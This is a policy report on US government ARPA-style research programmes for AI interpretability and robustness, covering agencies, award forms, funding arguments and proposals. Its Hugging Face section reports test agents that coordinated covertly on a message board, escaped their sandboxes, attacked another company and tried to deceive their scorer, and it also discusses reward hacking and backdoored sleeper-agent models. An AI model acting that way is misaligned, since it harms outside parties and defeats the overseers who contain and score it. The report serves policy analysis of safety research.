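# Government research programmes on AI interpretability and robustness, run on the ARPA model

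## How ARPA-style programmes work and who the public bodies are

An ARPA-style programme is a time-limited research effort in which one manager has the authority to contract outside teams to reach a stated technical goal. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958. It is now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Other US departments and several other countries have copied its model for intelligence, energy, health and general science. Since the late 2010s, US agencies have also used the model for research on making AI systems understandable and resistant to attack. The main recent example is AI Forge, which DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in June 2026.

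### The research aims in plain terms

Four words appear repeatedly in government plans for this research. An online shop that lets an AI assistant answer customers and pay refunds can illustrate all four.

*Interpretability* is research on explaining why an AI system behaves as it does, using either its internal workings or its behaviour. In the shop, it would help the owner find out why the assistant paid one customer and refused another with the same complaint.

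*Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone attacks it. For example, a customer might hide the words "approve in full" in a photograph of a receipt.

In US government plans, *control* means techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. For example, an assistant that handles refunds should keep to the limit the owner set, and should not start paying doubtful claims because happy customers leave better ratings. AI safety researchers often use the word more narrowly, for safeguards that hold even if the model works against them.

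*Assurance* means producing evidence that justifies trusting a system for a particular use. For the shop, this would be a record of tests, attempted attacks and error rates. Based on that record, the owner could let the assistant pay refunds of up to $50 without human approval and send larger claims to a person.

### From a problem to a result

An ARPA-style programme begins with a programme manager, an official who usually serves a fixed term (commonly three to five years at DARPA) and often comes from a university or a company. The manager spends the first months talking to researchers, holding workshops and writing the case for a programme. DARPA judges the case using questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s. The manager must state the aim without jargon and explain how people pursue it today, where that falls short, what is new in the approach, who would care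 if it worked, and what the risks, cost and duration are. The manager must also set out the midterm and final "exams", and so has to commit to a way of recognising success before the agency spends much money.

Once the agency's leadership approves the case, the manager publishes a solicitation, often called a "broad agency announcement" in the US. It sets out the problem, the phases and the measures of progress, and applicants propose their own methods. Government reviewers assess each proposal against the published criteria, and the manager recommends a set for funding, giving as much weight to how the proposals fit together as to their individual merit. The manager can back two teams with rival methods, or pass over a strong proposal because it duplicates another. The teams that win awards are called performers.

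ARPA-style programmes release money in phases, with a test between them. For example, a programme might aim to detect hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in trained AI models. In a typical design, six teams might get eighteen months to find the triggers in small models prepared by an independent evaluator. The three most promising teams would then move on to larger models, and any methods that still worked in the last phase would be tested on a system that a government user runs. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart of DARPA, ran a real programme on this problem, called TrojAI. NIST, the US standards agency, scored each team's detectors on models the team had not seen, so no team graded its own work.

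The agency typically commits only to the first phase and holds the later ones as options, so it can end a team's weak work simply by declining the next option. Managers also move money between teams mid-phase when one approach is doing better than the others. At the end of the programme, a military service, an intelligence agency, a company or a standards body takes over the result, a step officials call transition. Good managers look for that user early, since the programme will close and they will leave.

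A badly chosen test in an ARPA-style programme rewards funded teams for meeting it without solving the problem. The sign of this is that scores keep rising but no prospective user finds the results helpful. The risk is acute for interpretability, because researchers do not agree on how to measure a good explanation. When a programme relies heavily on one programme manager, a successor may inherit goals they would never have set and change the milestones soon after taking over. If nobody has lined up a user, the programme may pass all its own tests and leave behind only a report and some unmaintained software.

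### Two other ways to spend the same money

With a peer-reviewed grant, the researcher chooses the question. NSF usually asks scientists from outside the agency to judge a proposal on its intellectual merit and wider benefits, and an NSF programme officer then recommends which proposals to fund. The grantee reports once a year and has wide freedom to change course. Disappointing results seldom end a grant. NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025, but it did so because the administration's priorities had changed. Peer-reviewed grants suit problems that nobody can yet turn into a test, which may include much of interpretability. They work less well when a dozen groups need to try their methods on the same models, or when a user needs an answer by a certain year.

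Scientists in a government laboratory are public employees or work for a contractor that runs the site. The laboratory can keep a team on one measurement problem for decades, and it can handle classified material or company secrets without negotiating access for each new outside team. But unlike an ARPA-style agency, it must find other work for permanent staff when it drops a line of research, and government pay makes it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want.

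The arrangements mix. In TrojAI an ARPA-style agency paid, outside teams did the research, and a government laboratory ran the tests.

### Grants, contracts and other transactions

The legal form of an award determines how much the government may steer the work and which rules the performer must follow. A 1977 US law distinguishes the ordinary forms by purpose.

| Form | Purpose | Government's part during the work |
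|---|---|---|
| Grant | Support for a public purpose, such as basic research | Little beyond reading reports |
| Cooperative agreement | The same as a grant | Substantial involvement alongside the recipient |
| Procurement contract | Purchase of goods or services for the government's own use | Sets requirements and checks deliverables under the federal procurement rules |
| Other transaction | Research or a prototype, under a special power from Congress | Whatever the two sides negotiate |

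An "other transaction" is an agreement that the law defines mostly by exclusion. Congress first gave DARPA the power to use them in 1989. Most procurement regulations do not apply, including the standard clauses on patents and cost accounting, so the agency and the performer negotiate these terms. A software company that has never sold to the government can therefore sign one without rebuilding its accounts to federal standards. In defence prototype work, the department may also move to production without a second competition if it awarded the first agreement competitively and the prototype succeeded. However, officials must negotiate protections that the regulations would otherwise supply, and a poor negotiator may give away rights to data or inventions that the public paid for.

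None of these forms of agreement is specific to the ARPA model. DARPA solicitations commonly allow several of them, and a university and a defence company in the same programme may sign different kinds.

### The four agencies

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, belongs to the Department of Defense and looks for technical advances with military value. It has no laboratories of its own. About a hundred programme managers contract the work out to companies, universities and other government bodies.

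IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, applies the same model for the US intelligence agencies, under the Director of National Intelligence. Much of the research it funds is unclassified and open to universities, although the intended users work in secret.

NSF is an independent federal agency that has funded science since 1950, mainly through peer-reviewed grants to universities. It invests more than $700 million a year in AI research, according to its overview page on the subject, *Super Intelligence*.

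NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Department of Commerce. It runs its own laboratories, develops measurement methods and writes voluntary guidelines for companies, but does not regulate them. It also houses the government's centre for testing advanced AI models. The centre's budget is tiny compared with NSF's. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

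### One centre, three names

The Biden administration founded that centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes its first tasks as assessing risks from AI, publishing safety benchmarks and convening a consortium on responsible development. The institute also wrote draft guidance for developers and, according to NIST, tested a model jointly with its British counterpart. It had no power to compel anyone, so it needed companies' agreement to get access to their models.

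The US AI Safety Institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name after the change of government. In late May 2025, Axios reported the planned name from two sources in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and described an early draft announcement that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

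SSTI, a non-profit organisation that follows science policy, set out the new mandate duty by duty. CAISI would:

1. help to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and assist industry with voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
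3. compare American systems with those of adversaries;
4. look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems;
5. work out evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
6. represent the United States abroad against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

Investing News Network saw the change as a sharp departure from the Biden years. But Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's view fits the testing work better, since voluntary agreements and model evaluations both continued. The comparison with adversaries and the campaign against foreign rules make the centre more political, and the emphasis on demonstrable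 risks leaves less room for speculative ones. None of CAISI's six duties involves hiring outside teams, so it can test or use what an ARPA-style programme produces, but it was not designed to run one.

The centre's third name followed Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, correspondence and policy documents. NIST last modified its topic page on the field, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. By 12 October CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, was calling the centre by its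 present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The order does not mention the centre. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so the order accounts for "Super Intelligence" in the new name and someone in the administration chose the rest. The order very likely prompted the change, in which case it happened within the two weeks after 29 September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as in 2025, with "SI" for "AI" throughout and "NIST staff" in place of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

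The executive order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence, so the term in a US research solicitation does not imply a machine far more capable than people. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans define. This definition covers systems as simple as a spam filter. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition, though Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can adopt one. A different definition might alter the reach of the laws under which NIST and NSF do their AI work.

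For now, both the old and new terms are in use. Agencies do not have to rewrite earlier contracts and grants, and statutes keep the old terms. NSF's link for finding "SI" funding still runs a search for "artificial intelligence". NIST's page for the centre still lists a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, uses the new wording in its title. Anyone tracing a programme across autumn 2026 has to search for both sets of terms.

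The centre's position within government is less settled than its duties. CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials. The centre formally remains part of NIST, whose head is also the centre's acting director.

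## Deciding whether government should pay for this research

Companies already spend heavily on AI, so a government that plans an ARPA-style programme has to explain why this part of the research needs public money. The usual explanation is market failure, meaning that companies acting in their own interest produce less of something than society as a whole would pay for. Two American organisations made that case in 2026. DARPA did so in DARPA's *AI Forge*, its guide for university teams that want to join the programme. Aaron Dorshow, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), did so in ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an August article urging Congress to fund the research. Together their reasoning runs as follows:

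1. Governments and companies want to use AI where failure is costly, and nobody can yet produce enough evidence to justify trusting it there.
2. The knowledge needed to produce that evidence is a shared good. If one company publishes a way to find hidden behaviour in a model, its rivals can use the method for nothing, so the company that paid keeps only part of the benefit.
3. Competition pushes companies to spend on capability first.
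4. Some users, above all in defence, have needs that promise no quick commercial return.
5. Philanthropists pay for some of the work, but too little.
6. Public money would add to private spending and would not replace it.

DARPA bases its case for public funding on the special needs of defence, and most of the other arguments come from ARI. ARI attributes the market failure partly to the difficulty of the research, since developers cannot inspect a trained model line by line as they would ordinary software. But difficulty alone does not show that a market has failed. Training a frontier model is also difficult, and companies pay for it because they expect to keep the profits. Companies underfund difficult research when they cannot keep enough of the reward for succeeding, so the case for public funding depends mainly on whether assurance is a shared good.

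How easily rivals can copy results also affects how long government should pay. DARPA wants to lower the risk of these research directions until frontier AI companies find them worth investing in. On that view, public funding can stop once a method works. But if rivals can copy every result for free, companies will hold back from investing even after the risk has gone, and government will have to keep paying.

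### The break-in at Hugging Face

ARI bases its argument on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through a given weakness and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had not given them internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. They left each other messages on this service, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

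The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI control, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

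Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the flags by another route, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained that way. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

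The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for ready-made solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Even though both teams could read the agents' written reasoning, it was hard to say why the agents acted as they did. Interpretability researchers hope to answer this kind of question.

### Whether more research would have prevented it

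Many of the failures were in ordinary practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July, when the leaders handling the repair still did not know about the message board.

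OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. After the incident, it tested the instructions and software that surround its public products and found that they could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these checks on its own systems and with hindsight, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards work. Even so, stopping the run in June did not require new scientific research.

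Other causes stem from unsolved problems. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers have known about it for at least a decade, and OpenAI reports that it persists in all current frontier language models. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Before the attack, DARPA had listed secure sandboxes for AI agents among AI Forge's research challenges.

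AI Forge had begun only the month before, so nothing it funded could have been ready. Public research could have prevented the break-in only if a programme had started years earlier, worked on containing agents, and produced something OpenAI was willing to run during its own tests. OpenAI might not have been willing, since it left off protections it already had.

The incident supports the market-failure argument better in another respect. Hugging Face bore part of the cost of OpenAI's test but had no say in how OpenAI ran it. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a company that does not pay the full cost of its accidents tends to spend too little on preventing them. Governments usually correct an externality by making the company pay, through liability law or regulation, whereas they subsidise research to fill gaps in knowledge. The case for funding research therefore depends on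 what OpenAI did not know how to do, and the damage to Hugging Face is a stronger argument for rules.

Relying on rules alone could also fail. If nobody knows how to contain a capable agent reliably, a legal duty to do so will produce paperwork or stop the activity altogether. The sign of this failure would be that companies pass their audits but still have the same accidents.

### What companies do already

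Frontier AI companies publish a good deal of interpretability research, even though their rivals can use the results. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo in favour of public funding from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, cites work from 2024 and 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Companies have private reasons to do this research because it helps them find faults in their own products, attract researchers and reassure customers. After the July incident, OpenAI put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning and delayed its largest training runs.

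Companies may publish research and still not do enough, however, and they can change their priorities quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. The extra spending on monitoring in 2026 came only after an accident. Both episodes fit the claim that competition pushes companies to favour capability, though one company's decisions cannot show how strong the effect is across the industry.

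AI systems now do some of the research too. OpenAI used automated monitors in its review of millions of records of its models' behaviour. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. If agents keep improving, government will have less reason to pay a university team for routine experiments that a company can run overnight. People with the skill and model access to check the agents' results will matter more.

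Independent checking is one kind of work that companies do not do well for themselves. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report, but it relied on free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders had affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction. It has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Public money could pay the investigators, but officials would have to negotiate access to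 the company separately or require it by law.

Companies also have little reason to develop shared measures, since a company that pays for a fair comparison may do badly in it. FAS suggests that NIST could start developing common measures of interpretability, but concedes that this may be premature.

The case for public funding of slow basic research is plausible but harder to judge. FAS quotes a 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers called for "significant investment in 'basic science'", and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that reliable understanding of a model's internals could take five to ten years. Companies benefit when others pay for research they need, so their calls for investment are weak evidence that they would not fund it themselves.

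Only some of AI Forge's fifteen challenges fit DARPA's description of them as problems that industry neglects because they lack immediate commercial payoff. Several have obvious commercial customers. A bank that lets AI agents handle payments, for example, also wants secure sandboxes, defences against poisoned training data and a record of which software an agent is running. The market is much smaller for an agent that works across several levels of classified information without leaking between them, or for a way to correct an agent in the middle of a military operation without slowing it down.

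A programme manager can apply this test to each challenge by asking who else would pay for a solution. If the manager skips it, public money may go to work that companies were about to do anyway. Signs of this would include funded teams repeatedly announcing methods that a company has just published, or companies moving their own safety researchers to other work as public projects take over their subjects.

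### How much money is involved

The available figures are not enough to measure the shortfall. Frontier AI companies do not report spending on interpretability or robustness separately. ARI calls philanthropic funding limited but gives no sum. As one indication of its scale, Open Philanthropy, a large private funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. NSF's AI spending covers every kind of AI research, so it is of little use for estimating spending on these two fields. For one short investigation, OpenAI gave METR model use worth 4% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget.

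These sums cover different periods and purposes, so adding them would be misleading. They suggest that dedicated funds for this research are in the tens of millions of dollars, and that a programme of similar size could noticeably enlarge the field outside the companies. What the companies themselves spend is missing, and that figure matters most for the market-failure argument. FAS recommends finding out which companies do enough interpretability work, and suggests that requiring companies to disclose how they use it before releasing a model could help. Government could also ask for spending figures from any company that takes part in a public programme.

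ARI argues that public money would not displace private money, citing the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose research funding raised the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. The comparison is imperfect. A drug company that builds on NIH research has a strong reason to invest its own money, because it can patent the drug and sell it for years. A company that builds on a public method for detecting deception in AI models may have nothing new to sell. Interpretability research also has no agreed end point, unlike ARI's other precedent, the Human Genome Project, which aimed to produce the full sequence of human DNA.

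### What studies of ARPA-type funding have found

Even if public money is justified, the ARPA model may be the wrong way to spend it. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the model suits research that serves a mission, on an early-stage technology where progress is still slow but could speed up sharply, when the existing system of companies, universities and funders is failing to move good ideas along. The argument is conceptual, so it helps to identify suitable problems but does not measure how well the model works.

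Interpretability meets these conditions fairly well. It has a clear use, current techniques explain only part of a model's behaviour, and the researchers with the best access to frontier models work for a few companies. Adversarial robustness is a more doubtful case. Researchers have worked on it for more than a decade without finding defences that reliably withstand attack, and it is unclear whether faster progress is near. The security of AI agents is a newer problem and may suit the ARPA model better.

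The best evidence on results comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by a related government programme and other clean-energy start-ups. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* puts the comparison set at 1,262 companies. The ARPA-E start-ups patented at twice the rate of similar firms, according to the UMass Amherst account of the study. Judged by venture capital, survival, and acquisitions or stock-market listings, they did better than rejected applicants but no better than other clean-energy start-ups.

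The group of 25 companies is small, and ARPA-E chose them because it thought them promising, so some of their advantage over rejected applicants may come from the selection. An earlier comparison of whole projects by ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, also favoured ARPA-E. It reported that ARPA-E projects were five times as likely as the Energy Department's other research projects to produce both a patent and a scientific publication. But Goldstein told the University of Cambridge that ARPA is "not a one-size-fits-all solution", and that there is no evidence it would work well as a fund for general science.

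*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger design and addresses a narrower question, whether government should specify the technology it wants. It studies US Air Force awards under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which reserves research money for small firms. In some competitions the Air Force specified a technology. In others, held at the same time, it let firms propose anything they thought it might need. The study compares firms that just won an award with firms that just missed one. These firms are nearly alike, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the award. The data cover some 21,000 proposals from about 6,700 firms.

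*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, published in Microeconomic Insights, reports that winning an open award raised a firm's chance of having the military adopt its technology by 11 percentage points, of later venture capital investment by 12 points and of patenting by 9. Awards for specified technologies had no positive effect on new technology, but made firms more dependent on further awards from the same programme.

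SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology firms, objected to an earlier version of the study because it did not compare the open competitions with the traditional programme. SBTC has an interest here because many small firms depend on traditional awards. The published study does compare the two kinds of competition, and its application data go back to 2003, which answers much of the complaint.

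### What carries over to AI safety research

The Air Force result gives programme managers good reason to state a problem and let applicants propose the solution. AI Forge partly does this. Its guide lists a question under each challenge and leaves the choice of method largely open, which gives applicants more freedom than the Air Force's specified topics did, but less than its open ones.

However, the rise in venture capital suggests that the open awards worked partly by attracting firms whose products also had civilian customers. If DARPA is right that its challenges have no quick commercial payoff, they would attract few such firms. The gains from public funding may therefore be smaller for the research where the case for it is strongest.

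Both studies also followed companies, while AI Forge pays universities. Academic safety researchers seldom seek patents or venture capital, so doubling the number of patents would mean little in their field. A better measure would be whether a frontier AI company or government agency still uses a method two years after the project ended. No study has yet applied such a test to an ARPA-style AI safety programme.

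ARPA-E's record may apply more directly, because clean energy shares a problem with AI assurance. Society gains from lower emissions, but the customer who buys the equipment gets little of that benefit. The start-ups produced more inventions but still struggled to sell them, and Physics Today reported that the researchers thought further government programmes and market incentives were needed. Research on AI assurance could likewise produce sound methods that companies don't use because running them takes time and money.

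Government can create some of the missing demand as a customer. FAS proposes that agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses should prefer systems that people can understand better, and should count poor understanding as a cost when they compare bids. Agencies cannot do this without a way to rank systems by interpretability, which FAS accepts does not yet exist. A programme could make developing one of these rankings an early research problem, since companies have little reason to pay for it.

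## Proposals for where the research should be run

American commissions and think tanks have proposed five ways to run government-funded research on AI interpretability and robustness: a new agency, a programme inside DARPA, a larger CAISI, institutes or independent laboratories funded by NSF, and prizes. Most are memos of a few pages that think tanks wrote to influence the AI Action Plan of July 2025 or the national research plan expected after it. They give more detail on what to study than on who would run the research. Nobody appears to have published a full design for an ARPA devoted to AI assurance, with a draft statute, hiring rules, annual budgets and a first set of programmes.

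### A new agency

The best-known proposal for a new body is for a National Technology Foundation, which would cover eight fields of technology, including AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise it on AI and defence, proposed the foundation in *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. It would be an independent agency alongside NSF that turned discoveries into working technology. Its budget would grow over five years to $20 billion a year, and the president would appoint its director, deputy director and a board to set policy. One unit would copy DARPA, with independent programme managers funding proposals from companies and universities. Other parts would make grants, hold prize competitions and run shared test facilities.

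The commission argued that developing technology costs more than basic science and fails more often, so the work needed an agency that accepts higher risks. It thought DARPA did this well, but only for national security and mostly through set programmes. It also asked Congress not to pay for the foundation by cutting NSF or DARPA, which made the plan expensive. Assurance would have been a small part of the plan. The commission's eleven research priorities for federal AI money included testing and verification, defences against attacks on machine learning, and standard measures of interpretability. A foundation with eight fields to cover could easily have neglected all three.

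Congress accepted the case for funding technology development but gave the work to NSF, which already had staff and a budget, instead of creating the foundation. NSF set up a directorate for technology and partnerships in March 2022, and that August the CHIPS and Science Act authorised $20 billion for it over five years, the amount the commission had wanted for a single year. Later appropriations fell far short of the authorised sums.

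*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a brief by Miyazono for the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, proposes an AI Security Office with $250 million for a pilot. Sleeper agents are models with hidden triggers, which IARPA studied in its TrojAI programme. Miyazono thinks TrojAI had the right subject but was too small and too far removed from the frontier AI companies. In the pilot, a red team would try to corrupt models by tampering with their training data, and a blue team would try to detect and prevent the damage. If the pilot worked, Congress could expand the office into a programme costing billions of dollars.

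Miyazono goes further into the office's structure than any other proposal for a dedicated body:

- The secretaries of commerce and defence would create the office by a joint memorandum and choose its director.
- One deputy director would come from the Commerce Department to deal with companies and standards bodies. The other would come from DARPA and select the performers.
- The deputy secretary of defence, the director of NIST and a deputy national security adviser would meet quarterly and vote on new projects and changes to the budget.
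- The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, spend about 80% of its money outside government and keep a branch in Silicon Valley for people who will not move to Washington.

The memorandum is meant to save time, but two parts of Miyazono's plan need Congress. He expects the Senate to confirm the director, and only Congress can create a Senate-confirmed post. He also wants the participating agencies to share one account, but federal law stops agencies from moving money between accounts without Congress's permission. An office created by memorandum alone would therefore have an interim head and borrowed funds, and either department could withdraw.

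One advantage of studying only sabotage is that an examiner who plants a trigger knows whether the blue team found it. But this focus leaves a large gap. Nobody had to tamper with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the office would have had little to offer there. The office still did not exist in 2026, when Fist, Khan and colleagues listed it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* among the things the two departments could create.

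The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes a far larger public-private project, costing "several billion dollars", under the Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as NIST. Government would build secure data centres, compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety research, and train models more powerful than any company could yet justify commercially. Outside researchers, few of whom can now study the largest models without restriction, would get access to large models for interpretability work. Compelling the companies to cooperate would need legislation, and several billion dollars would not keep the project ahead of industry for long. US firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025).

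### A programme inside DARPA and its partners

Most think tanks preferred to use existing agencies. The fullest plan of this kind is *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published six weeks before the Action Plan. It names three research problems: understanding the unexpected abilities and behaviour of AI systems as they grow, protecting the hardware and data centres they run on, and preparing for a world with many AI agents. The third covers agents that coordinate covertly and failures that spread from one agent to the next.

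Kraprayoon's main proposal is a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, which DARPA and NSF would lead jointly using other transaction agreements. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to results and full commercial rights. The government could use the results for its own purposes without limit. These terms might persuade companies to join, but they weaken the case for public money because much of the benefit would go to the members, especially if they kept the best methods to themselves. A programme manager who adopted these terms would need to decide which results everyone may use.

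The memo matches other kinds of funding to how mature the research is. For early ideas, NSF would use fast grants, which its staff can award without outside peer review. Kraprayoon cites an older NSF scheme of this type in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative" results, though that figure depends heavily on who judged the results. DARPA and IARPA would run the riskier programmes with national security uses. For problems with clear milestones, such as building a secure environment for large training runs, government could create a temporary research organisation solely to solve the problem, or promise in advance to buy a working solution.

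A fellowship would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and recruit scientists for fixed terms to award the fast grants. Kraprayoon estimates the cost at about $40 million a year including the grants, and suggests that those who did well could go on to become programme managers at DARPA or NSF. He thinks agencies could start under existing law by moving 5–10% of their AI research funds to security and assurance. NSF puts its AI funding at more than $700 million a year, so its share alone would be roughly $35–70 million. This would take money from other AI researchers, who would probably object, and Kraprayoon accepts that without new funds the effort would have to start smaller.

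The Action Plan, as quoted in DARPA's guide to AI Forge, called for a programme "led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI at DOC and NSF". This resembles Kraprayoon's joint arrangement, but with DARPA in the lead and CAISI added. The resemblance is weak evidence that his memo shaped the plan, because several organisations had been asking for federal research on these subjects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025) had asked civilian and defence research agencies, in its submission to the planning process, to prioritise AI security and use their special contracting powers for it.

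Kraprayoon works at IAPS, whose researchers published their reactions within days of the plan's release. The IAPS response is a collection of signed comments on everything from chip exports to incident response, so it does not add up to a single design. Several comments bear on the research:

- Joe O'Brien welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to take on further subjects that industry neglects, such as how AI agents interact. A year later the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board, which makes this one of the response's better judgements.
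- Bill Anderson-Samways wanted DARPA to fund research on secure hardware and supply chains, because the plan's military data centres could not otherwise withstand the most capable states.
- Kraprayoon wanted the Defense Department's proposed virtual proving ground to include tests designed for frontier models, with outside experts checking the vendors' own evaluations.
- Shaun Ee and O'Brien counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan. They warned that no statute established the centre and that it needed enough money for what the plan asked of it.
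- Cara Labrador wanted a reserve of experts who already held security clearances, since government cannot wait months to hire in a crisis.

Jenny Marron, IAPS's director of policy, raised the most serious problem for a programme in an existing agency. The first three executive orders after the plan promoted AI development but left out the plan's security measures, while agencies were losing staff and money. A programme that needs no new law can start quickly, but it has no budget of its own and must compete with the agency's other work. Its managers can check for this by tracking whether awards shrink or are delayed whenever the agency's budget is.

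IAPS also surveyed experts on 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, according to its submission on the national research plan. A programme manager could use the results to choose subjects, though experts tend to rate their own fields highly.

The interpretability memo from FAS also works through existing agencies, but it starts with the national research plan. The steps are:

1. The White House's science council names interpretability a strategic priority in the plan.
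2. The budget office tells agencies to align their spending requests with it.
3. DARPA, NSF and others ask Congress for the money.
4. Congress appropriates it, and the agencies launch grants, prizes, tax credits or promises to buy.

This procedure would give interpretability its own funding, which Kraprayoon's reallocation would not, but it is slow. A priority set in late 2025 could hardly have affected spending before the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and any of the four bodies could have dropped it before it was funded.

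FAS also wants DARPA, NSF and CAISI to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. Government experts would attack AI systems intended for high-stakes uses, and the researchers would use interpretability tools to explain and repair the weaknesses. Repeating the attacks on the repaired systems would give the research a practical test. FAS suggests that the tools might also help developers correct outdated facts in a model, remove dangerous knowledge and block attempts to bypass its safeguards. The memo includes no budget, and FAS accepts that a safety strategy also needs evaluations and control measures.

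### How long a new agency takes

ARPA-E, for energy, and ARPA-H, for health, are the nearest precedents for an ARPA for AI assurance. An expert committee of the National Academies proposed ARPA-E in 2005. Congress authorised it in 2007, but the Bush administration doubted that it was needed, and it received no money until 2009. President Biden supported ARPA-H from the start. He requested $6.5 billion for it in 2021, and Congress provided $1 billion the following March. The health secretary set it up inside the National Institutes of Health before Congress had passed a law defining its powers.

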